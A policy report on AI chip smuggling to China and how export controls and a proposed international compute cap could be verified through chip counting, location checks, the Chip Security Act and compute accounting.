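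- American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company. According to the indictment, that company had no capacity to store or use what it was buying.
- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its findings, the group calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

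Inspections can miss smuggled chips. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to Congress, cites reporting that smugglers who had notice of a visit deceived the inspectors. Enforcement is also short of money. CNAS calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were, regrettably, taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and blamed a "very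 complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

Scott also said that the committee would demand that Nvidia preserve every document on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Preserving them may matter more than the acknowledgement, because Nvidia's sales and service records are among the few that could connect a chip to its later owners. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

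### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This appears to be Epoch AI's estimate, which has a median of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

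The estimate rests on the idea that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so that one can count at either end. For the first count Epoch AI listed every public allegation of diversion and adjusted the total, roughly as follows:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

The allegations come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, close to nine-tenths of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, neither of which is proven. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in China, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half arrived. By contrast, a plea deal in a smaller case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. After discounts for these uncertainties, the first count has a median of about 530,000.

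The second count multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year. Sales per seller are far less certain, and Epoch assumes a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. The median for this count is about 700,000.

CNAS had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and one through working cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass part of it on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a third estimate. Epoch AI sets the three side by side, with 90% ranges in brackets:

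| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | not separately estimated | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took its seller model from CNAS, so a mistake in the CNAS assumptions would affect all three. Epoch AI's range is also narrower than either of its two counts would give, partly because it averaged them, which automatically narrows a range. The two counts share some cases, so they are not really independent checks on each other.

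By far the largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%, and bases the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%. Nobody has a good way to choose between these estimates, and more indictments would not settle the question, since they could reflect either more smuggling or better policing.

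Even so, the low end is large compared with what a training run needs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s, so the low end of 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for nine runs at once, the median for about twenty, and the high end for fifty. But no single violator has all of these chips. Many sellers in the Journal's and the Times's reporting sold dozens of chips a month, or filled orders of 200 to 300. The stock is also a mixture of A100s, H100s, H200s and newer Blackwell chips, and a mixed cluster is less efficient because the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish.

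How much this helps depends on the cap. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take more than three years to perform 10^26 FLOP but only twelve days to perform 10^24. Scattering smuggled chips therefore protects a cap of 10^26 fairly well, unless a state gathers them together, but does almost nothing to protect a cap as low as the one in the draft treaty.

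### Finding chips already sold

None of this counting covers chips that left the factory before anyone kept a register. Under the draft treaty, intelligence services and domestic police in the member countries would search for these chips together, and any they found would be moved into monitored facilities. The draft relies on declarations, electricity records and short-notice inspections, to which Scher and colleagues add supply chain records, public sources and whistleblowers.

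These methods work best when inspectors compare their results, because a declaration alone shows only what the owner admits. If sales records put 5,000 chips with a company that declares 3,000, or a building draws far more power than its declared machines could use, inspectors know where to go first. They would still miss a small group of chips that has no surviving sales record and uses too little power to stand out. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends a central chip registry alongside location checks, and the same registry could hold the results of the search.

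If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will provide 40% of the world's computing power in a year, 16% in two and 6% in three, even if none of them break. That gives critics some grounds to say that the search for existing chips is hardly worth the trouble. But according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, earlier generations have remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years, and in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H100's generation, which dates from 2022.

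The reply works for the question of who will lead at the frontier. For a cap, it faces the draft's objection that the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 32,000 is about 0.15% of that. Those chips will compute just as fast in 2028 as they do now, and better algorithms will let each one achieve more. An old, untraced cluster therefore becomes steadily more dangerous to the cap even as it matters less to the race, at least until its parts wear out.

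A government that can't manage the search could still register every new chip from now on and let the number of untraced chips slowly fall as they fail. This would suit a high cap better than a low one, and it would work only if registration began soon. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more hardware will spread and the more the supply chain's bottlenecks may loosen.

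### Whether legal sales leave more chips missing or fewer

Looser export rules push the count in two directions. A buyer who can get chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler, and the sale leaves a record. But every legal sale also adds chips, owners and middlemen for the enforcer to follow. If L is the number of extra chips sold under licence, u the share of them that the enforcer loses track of, and r the number of smuggled chips that each licensed one replaces, then

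change in unaccounted chips = L × (u − r)

Loosening controls improves the count only if approved sales displace more smuggled chips than the number of approved chips that go astray. If all 879,000 approved chips were delivered and 5% went astray, that would be about 44,000 chips, more than a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. The sales would have to displace at least that many smuggled chips to avoid making the count worse.

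The condition is even stricter for a compute cap, because a chip in a known building still counts as unaccounted for if nobody checks what it computes. Without such checks, u is 1. A licensed chip is very unlikely to displace more than one smuggled chip of the same power, so legal sales can at best leave the unaccounted total unchanged. Current export licences mostly cover who has the chips, rather than what the chips compute.

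Some evidence suggests that r is above zero. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules for China, and in April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips between then and July, when the US government relented. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall at first, but China then restricted imports of the H20, so Epoch AI can't say whether smuggling picked up again. But the most sought-after smuggled chip between April and July was the B200, which is far better than an H20 and also better than an H200, so legal sales of the weaker chips are unlikely to satisfy buyers who want it.

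Buyers can also switch between buying chips and renting computing power. Tang and Tran expect that plentiful H200s would reduce Chinese demand for American cloud computing, and that tighter limits on renting could push companies back toward smuggled hardware. A fall in smuggling after a round of licensing might therefore have little to do with the licences.

We can't yet tell from the H200 policy, because so few chips have shipped. Shipments to customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to AiSeek. That could change. Liu reports in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount* that Beijing plans to let some of its largest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease a shortage.

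If licensed H200s displace smuggled ones, the change should appear first in prices. Smuggled servers have sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The premium on H200s should shrink, while the premium on B200s, which remain banned, should stay about the same. If both premiums fall together, the cause is probably something else, such as a glut or a crackdown on buyers. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures should also narrow, but more slowly.

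Estimating u requires an audit. BIS, or an inspector whom both governments accept, would draw a random sample of delivered serial numbers and ask to see those chips within a few days. The sample has to be random because a buyer who chose it would leave out any missing chips. If the inspector checks 300 chips and finds every one, the loss rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 879,000 is still 8,790 chips. Only 320 missing chips would be enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. To show that losses are probably below that number, the inspector would have to check roughly 8,000 chips and find them all.

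## Checking where exported chips are

Inspecting 8,000 chips in person requires inspectors, travel and the consent of every country involved, and the results start to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. A regulator would prefer a check that is easy enough to repeat every day. Location verification means checking that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Methods range from sending a person to look at the chip to having the chip answer signals from a distant server.

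### Five kinds of check

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares these methods by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, a method is verifiable if an outsider can confirm the result without trusting the chip's owner, accurate if the result is precise enough to tell a permitted place from a forbidden one, secure if it is hard to fake, and repeatable if the regulator can run it again for as long as the chip is in use.

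CSET reviewed five kinds of check, one of which, geolocation, comes in three forms:

| Method | How it works | An obvious way to cheat | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and looks at the chips | Fill the racks with replicas | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Fetch the chips back from wherever they really are | No |
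| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Stage or fake the video | No |
| Inventory software | Software on the owner's machines lists the chips | Alter the software or its reports | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | Broadcast false signals to the receiver | No |
| Geolocation by network | The regulator infers the place from the networks the chip connects to | Route the connection through another country | No |
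| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Extract the chip's secret key | Yes |

All the methods that failed fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. They are probably insecure because each relies on something the owner controls, such as the camera, the software or the antenna's surroundings. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could use AI to generate a synthetic video feed. By contrast, a visiting inspector sees the hardware directly, and a ping relies on the speed of light, which the owner can't change.

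Physical inspection can still fail. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, companies can pass audits by showing inspectors non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector could detect the replicas by switching the machines on and verifying each chip's identity, which is also the first step of a ping-based check.

### How a ping-based check works

The method needs a secret key inside each chip, a matching public key on file with whoever runs the check, and a set of trusted servers at known places. One check goes as follows:

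1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip signed the number.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers repeat the measurement from other places, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the resulting circles.

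Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip's signing add delay. Nothing can make the round trip shorter than the travel time, so the delay sets only an upper limit on the distance.

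The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal travels through fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious enforcer would allow for 1,500 km. That is still precise enough in many places. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a response within about one millisecond to rule out China under the same assumption.

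CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays make the result less accurate. The method therefore can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Parts of Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, are less than 32 km from Singapore, so a ping might not show which of the two countries a chip is in.

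The ping's imprecision matters less for export controls than for a compute cap. An export official mostly wants to know that a chip has not gone to China, and placing it within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide is often precise enough. The ping is too coarse for an inspector enforcing a cap, who wants to know whether the chip is in a monitored building or an unmonitored one across town.

### How a smuggler could defeat it

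A smuggler can't make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia by passing the server's messages through a computer there, because the number still has to travel to China for signing and back, and the server times the whole trip. The smuggler can only lengthen the delay, which AI Frontiers notes would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the entire globe, and could alert regulators.

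A smuggler could defeat the location check by copying the secret key out of the chip. A cheap computer in Malaysia could sign each number and answer in time while the chip trains models in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The method would have to be nearly as accurate across millions of chips, since a 1% error rate would raise 10,000 false alarms per million chips.

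Extracting keys probably takes more skill than filing false paperwork, so the method should work better against small resellers than against a state with its own chip laboratories. According to Voltgrid News, Tech Times also warns that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A state that secretly gathers thousands of chips for one training run is such an adversary.

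A simpler problem is that chips can't respond to timing checks when they are switched off. IAPS notes that these checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. For example, the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be sitting in Hong Kong in November could not have responded to a ping while crated. The regulator would need to set a deadline for every new chip's first reply and treat late chips as missing until somebody found them.

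Older chips may never be able to support location checks. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself, works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes the generation of the H100 and H200, which most of the largest known clusters still used in late 2025. AI Frontiers, however, says a firmware update could add the check to existing chips, because they already have the hardware to communicate. But nobody can make the holder of a smuggled chip install the update.

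### What the cost simulation compared

The CSET researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that passed, ping-based checks and physical inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

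The result may be so one-sided because most of the cost of ping-based checks is in setting up the system, and checking another chip then costs almost nothing. IAPS estimated that a purely software-based scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China, $1 million is a little over a dollar per chip. If an inspection abroad costs $10,000 (an invented figure), $1 million pays for 100 visits, each covering one site on one day. The IAPS estimate leaves out the work of following up suspicious results, which could easily cost more than the pings.

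Running many scenarios makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one guess about prices or smuggling rates. It does less to guard against errors in assumptions the scenarios share, such as how the model represents a smuggler who tries to beat the check. The simulation also counts detections but not deterrence. Feldgoise expects the added cost to make some smugglers give up, but says that exactly how many is unknowable.

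Detections per dollar is a sensible measure for an agency with a small budget that wants leads. It can mislead when the goal is to enforce a low compute cap, which depends on how many chips go undetected. If smugglers diverted 1,000 H100s, a $1 million system that found 600 of them would make more than six times as many detections per dollar as a $10 million system that found 950. But the cheaper system would miss 400 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, while the more expensive one would miss 50, which would need more than a year and a half for the same run. CSET itself recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on leads, and IAPS suggests using timing checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

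### The dispute over making checks compulsory

The main American proposal for compulsory checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It has become looser with each draft. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require mechanisms on covered chips "that implement location verification". An August 2025 House redraft allowed a year.

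The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act keeps the one-year deadline but changes what the mechanism must do. According to the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the mechanism must show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Commerce may choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. That seems a fair reading, though Commerce could still write stricter rules under the same wording.

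The change of purpose would make the act less useful for enforcing a compute cap. A company could move 5,000 chips from a declared data centre in Malaysia to a hidden one nearby without diverting any to a destination of concern, and a mechanism that met the March text could fail to detect the move.

The committee version cleared the way for a vote of the full House on 26 March 2026, according to BISI. By November, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

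The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

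The two statements may be less contradictory than they look. Getting an honest customer's chip to report its location is fairly easy, and Nvidia had announced a tool that could help with this, Fleet Intelligence, three months before the association wrote its objection. Building a system that still works when the chip's owner attacks it is much harder, and no test at the scale of the chip trade has shown that anyone can. The association's criticism would apply more strongly to a law that required a system to withstand such attacks than to one that accepted a system that works only for honest customers.

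Other critics worry about side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory tracking features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, thinks the act's enforcement provisions might fail to meet their security aims and could hurt the American chip industry, but would redesign the act rather than abandon it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that the act would not give the government a built-in key, unlike the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let police read private messages.

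The security risk depends on the chip's design. A chip that only signs random numbers doesn't have to accept commands from outside, though the added code might still contain mistakes an attacker could use. Attackers would have much more reason to target a chip that outsiders can switch off. Foster wants to move towards such chips, and plans a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

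On 30 November 2026, while Congress was negotiating, Nvidia announced on its own initiative that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

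The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It estimates location from data that the servers report about themselves and from communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). So it combines something like inventory software, which failed CSET's security test, with something like a ping, which passed. Its security depends largely on who runs the servers that measure the delays and whether a customer can edit the records before an audit.

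Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips so far, about a ninth of the number BIS approved for China alone. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement would apply to a cloud company like Megaspeed, but apparently not to a trading company that buys servers and passes them on, the kind of route prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

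### Whether location checks would make larger exports safe

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would allow more exports. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* calls the law essential to "the aggressive diffusion of America’s AI technology stack", since sellers could be confident that chips had reached their intended buyers. Allowing more exports in return for more information about where the chips are makes good sense if the aim is to keep them out of China.

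A compute cap needs more from the checks, and how much more depends on the cap. If E is the number of chips exported, d the share that someone diverts, and p the share of diverted chips that the enforcer finds in time, then

chips still missing = E × d × (1 − p)

Suppose that smugglers divert 5% of exports and that all the missing chips are H100s that reach one violator, who trains for 90 days. The enforcer then has to find at least the following shares of the diverted chips:

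| Cap | Tolerable missing chips | Share to find if 500,000 are exported | Share to find if 1 million are exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | none | 36% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 87% | 94% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 98.7% | 99.4% |

Even a mediocre system for checking where exported chips are could make up for a doubling of exports if the cap is 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require almost perfect checks, and checks on a capable state won't be that reliable.

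The enforcer also has to find the chips quickly. A violator with 2,400 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, so a yearly inspection would come too late. With daily pings, the enforcer would learn within a day or two that a group of chips had stopped responding. This speed may be the greatest advantage of pings for enforcing a cap.

But chips also stop responding because of power cuts, repairs, network faults and breakdowns, so a silent chip may not have been smuggled. If 1% of 500,000 honestly owned chips are silent on a given day, the enforcer has 5,000 to explain, nearly sixteen times the number that could break the lower cap. A person Reuters interviewed in 2025 described the benefit as sorting chips into those that smugglers very probably haven't taken and those that need investigating. The second group would include so many innocent cases that inspectors would still have many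 visits to make.

Inspectors could at least use the checks to decide where to start. If pings placed 4,000 chips around a city whose declared data centres held 3,000, inspectors would know that about 1,000 were in an undeclared building nearby. But they would need to see the location records. The CAIS Action Fund explains that under the act, companies would keep this data and notify the authorities only if there was credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That protects customers' privacy, but a treaty inspector, especially one from a rival country, could hardly rely on figures that an American company kept to itself.

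An export rule also leaves large parts of the world's chip stock unchecked. It doesn't cover Huawei's chips or chips that stay in the United States, where Chinese companies can legally buy the same models, as BISI points out. A cap that bound the United States and China would need equivalent checks on both.

Even a perfect system would show only where a chip is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Reporters could not trace some of the chips, but those that stayed in Megaspeed's declared data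 centres would have passed every location check while its Chinese customers trained on them.

Exports could therefore rise fairly safely with location checks on every chip if smuggling were the only danger and the cap were high. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a country with 50,000 H100s could exceed the cap in fourteen hours without moving any chips.

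## Checking what chips are used for, including rented ones

An inspector who has located 50,000 chips still has to find out what they are computing. The owner will usually say that they are running finished models for banks, hospitals and ministries. This is plausible, since most of a country's chips would be used this way, but a chip that can run a large model can nearly always help to train one.

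Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Running a typical language model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes those two operations plus about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, but it's the same kind of arithmetic on the same hardware. Chips that could only run models would save inspectors a lot of work, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists them among the technologies whose development has to start early.

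For ordinary chips, the paper describes "compute accounting". The owner keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors test whether the register is true. The owner then has to show that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run:

unverified chip-hours × useful FLOP per chip-hour < C

where C is the cap. An H100 at 40% of peak speed performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours and one of 10^26 takes 69 million. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s provide 108 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner can't account for 5% of them because of repairs, idle time and poor record-keeping. Those 5.4 million hours would be enough for nearly eight runs of 10^24 FLOP, but for less than a tenth of one run of 10^26.

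### Ways to test the owner's register

Five methods could help, and they differ a lot in what the owner has to give away:

| Method | What it needs | How ready it is | What the owner reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding small sites | Declarations, and visits to count chips | Usable now | The site's address and number of chips |
| Continuous inspection | Resident inspectors, cameras and the host's consent | Usable now | Layout and routines, plus customers and code if inspectors see job records |
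| Limits on connections between chips | Physical access and slightly modified equipment | Probably close | Cabling and traffic volumes, but no code |
| Re-running logged work | Complete logs and a data centre that both sides trust | Needs years of development | Code, data and weights, though only inside the trusted data centre |
| On-chip reporting | A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Anything from a yes-or-no answer to the contents of memory |

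The readiness estimates mostly follow *Mechanisms to Verify*, which dates from November 2024 and assumes that the cheat is a state with ample resources.

Excluding small sites saves the most work. A site with 500 H100s would need almost 16 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so an enforcer of a cap at that level could count the site's chips and do little other monitoring. But the same site could perform 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, so if the cap were that low, an enforcer could safely ignore only tiny sites, like the 16-chip groups in the draft treaty.

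At larger sites, inspectors could stay permanently. Cameras would show whether chips leave the building, but not what they compute. For that, inspectors would need the scheduling records, which list the jobs that ran on each chip, or some outside sign of the work, such as power draw. Thousands of chips training one model compute and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while power use during inference follows users' demand. But an owner who knows about the meter can disguise the pattern, and *Mechanisms to Verify* expects power readings alone to be a poor guide against a determined state. The readings would be more useful if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record what known jobs look like. The paper argues more generally that deeper access can often make up for missing technology. This makes continuous inspection the best choice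 for a government in a hurry, if the other side will accept the intrusion.

Limits on connections can restrict what chips are used for without anyone inspecting code. In training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, whereas in text inference little has to leave a group of chips except the text itself. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

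This could work because text takes up far less bandwidth than gradients. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow link carries one megabyte per second. It can then pass about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. A full set of gradients for a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and would need 2.3 days to cross the same link. Ordinary training exchanges gradients after every step and takes tens of thousands of steps, so training across several groups joined by such links would be far too slow.

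However, a group can still train by itself. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform 10^24 FLOP and 62 years to perform 10^26. Reinforcement learning is another weak point, because much of it involves generating practice answers, which are text. Many groups could generate the answers while one group updated the model, though the violator would still have to send out the new weights from time to time.

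### Re-running samples, from Shavit's proposal to later reports

The idea of re-running logged work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the first detailed plan for checking training runs this way. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) The plan works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a full record of each training run, including the code, the data and intermediate copies of the model.
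3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner has to match each one to a recorded run.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of those runs to confirm that the recorded code and data really produce the recorded weights.

Rerunning part of a computation rarely gives exactly the same results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and that order can change. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, but with a tolerance small enough that a forged result would not pass.

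Sampling keeps the cost down. If a share f of the register is false and inspectors re-run n random entries of equal size, then

chance of catching at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows how this applies to a site with 50,000 H100s whose owner conceals one run over 90 days, assuming that a re-run always exposes a false entry.

| Size of hidden run | Share of the site's chip-hours | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
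|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 64% | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4% | 46 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.64% | about 470 |

Checking even 470 samples at one large site seems manageable. Ensuring that the register is complete is harder, since nobody can sample an entry that the owner left out. Re-running inference also means reading what users typed, which could include medical records or government documents.

Later work kept Shavit's sampling but changed much of the scheme around it. *Mechanisms to Verify* treats re-running as one part of compute accounting and adds connection limits and other signs of what chips are doing. It also treats where to do the re-running as a central problem. The owner won't send valuable code to a rival's data centre, and the rival won't trust results from the owner's, so both need a facility that each has checked, which the paper calls "a tall order".

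*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes combining special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified data centre that can check computations without disclosing them. The scheme has to work even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can split training across many sites with little loss. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 supports planning for fast improvement.

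With on-chip reporting, hardware would do more of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and report only whether they match. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with, which would make connection limits harder to evade. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The paper suggests that technicians could retrofit one version to existing chips. But they would first have to find the chips, and the owners would have to give them access.

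### Secrets, and the difficulty of proving that nothing happened

Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security. To show that it is keeping its chips within a limit, a state has to disclose something about how it uses them, and it may believe that the disclosure makes it less safe. The same data centre might hold a company's best model, an intelligence agency's surveillance tools and military plans. An inspector who can read the job records may learn about all of them, and a device that reports on chips could give a foreign spy service a way in. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even these sensitive uses, and they regard the conflict as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

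One way to protect these secrets is to have a machine check them and report only the result to people. Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", which can restrict a chip to running code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's data. But *Mechanisms to Verify* doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a capable state. Moving military work to separate sites would also help, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible. But the treaty's inspectors couldn't enter those military sites, so the chips there would count as unaccounted for.

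They also identify an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. A single authentic log can prove that a training run took place, but to prove that none did, the owner has to explain nearly every chip-hour and the inspector has to be confident that there are no other chips. Compute accounting explains the chip-hours by replacing "we did not train" with a list of what the chips did instead, which inspectors can test. It does not help rule out other chips, which depends on the counting and location checks at earlier steps.

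Harack and colleagues are still fairly optimistic. They point out that modern cryptography already verifies identities and messages across the internet. That is encouraging for similar tasks, such as proving that a log came from a particular chip. However, enforcing limits on AI development also requires ruling out hidden activity, which internet cryptography doesn't have to do.

They judge overall that rules on data-centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Agreements to share AI chips are verifiable now, provided the sending state finds the risk of misuse tolerable. An exporter can therefore make a deal on chips well before it can check how the buyer uses them.

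The delay also makes the task harder, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous run needs. A verification system designed around today's large runs could be finished on schedule and still miss smaller runs that had become dangerous.

### Training spread over many sites

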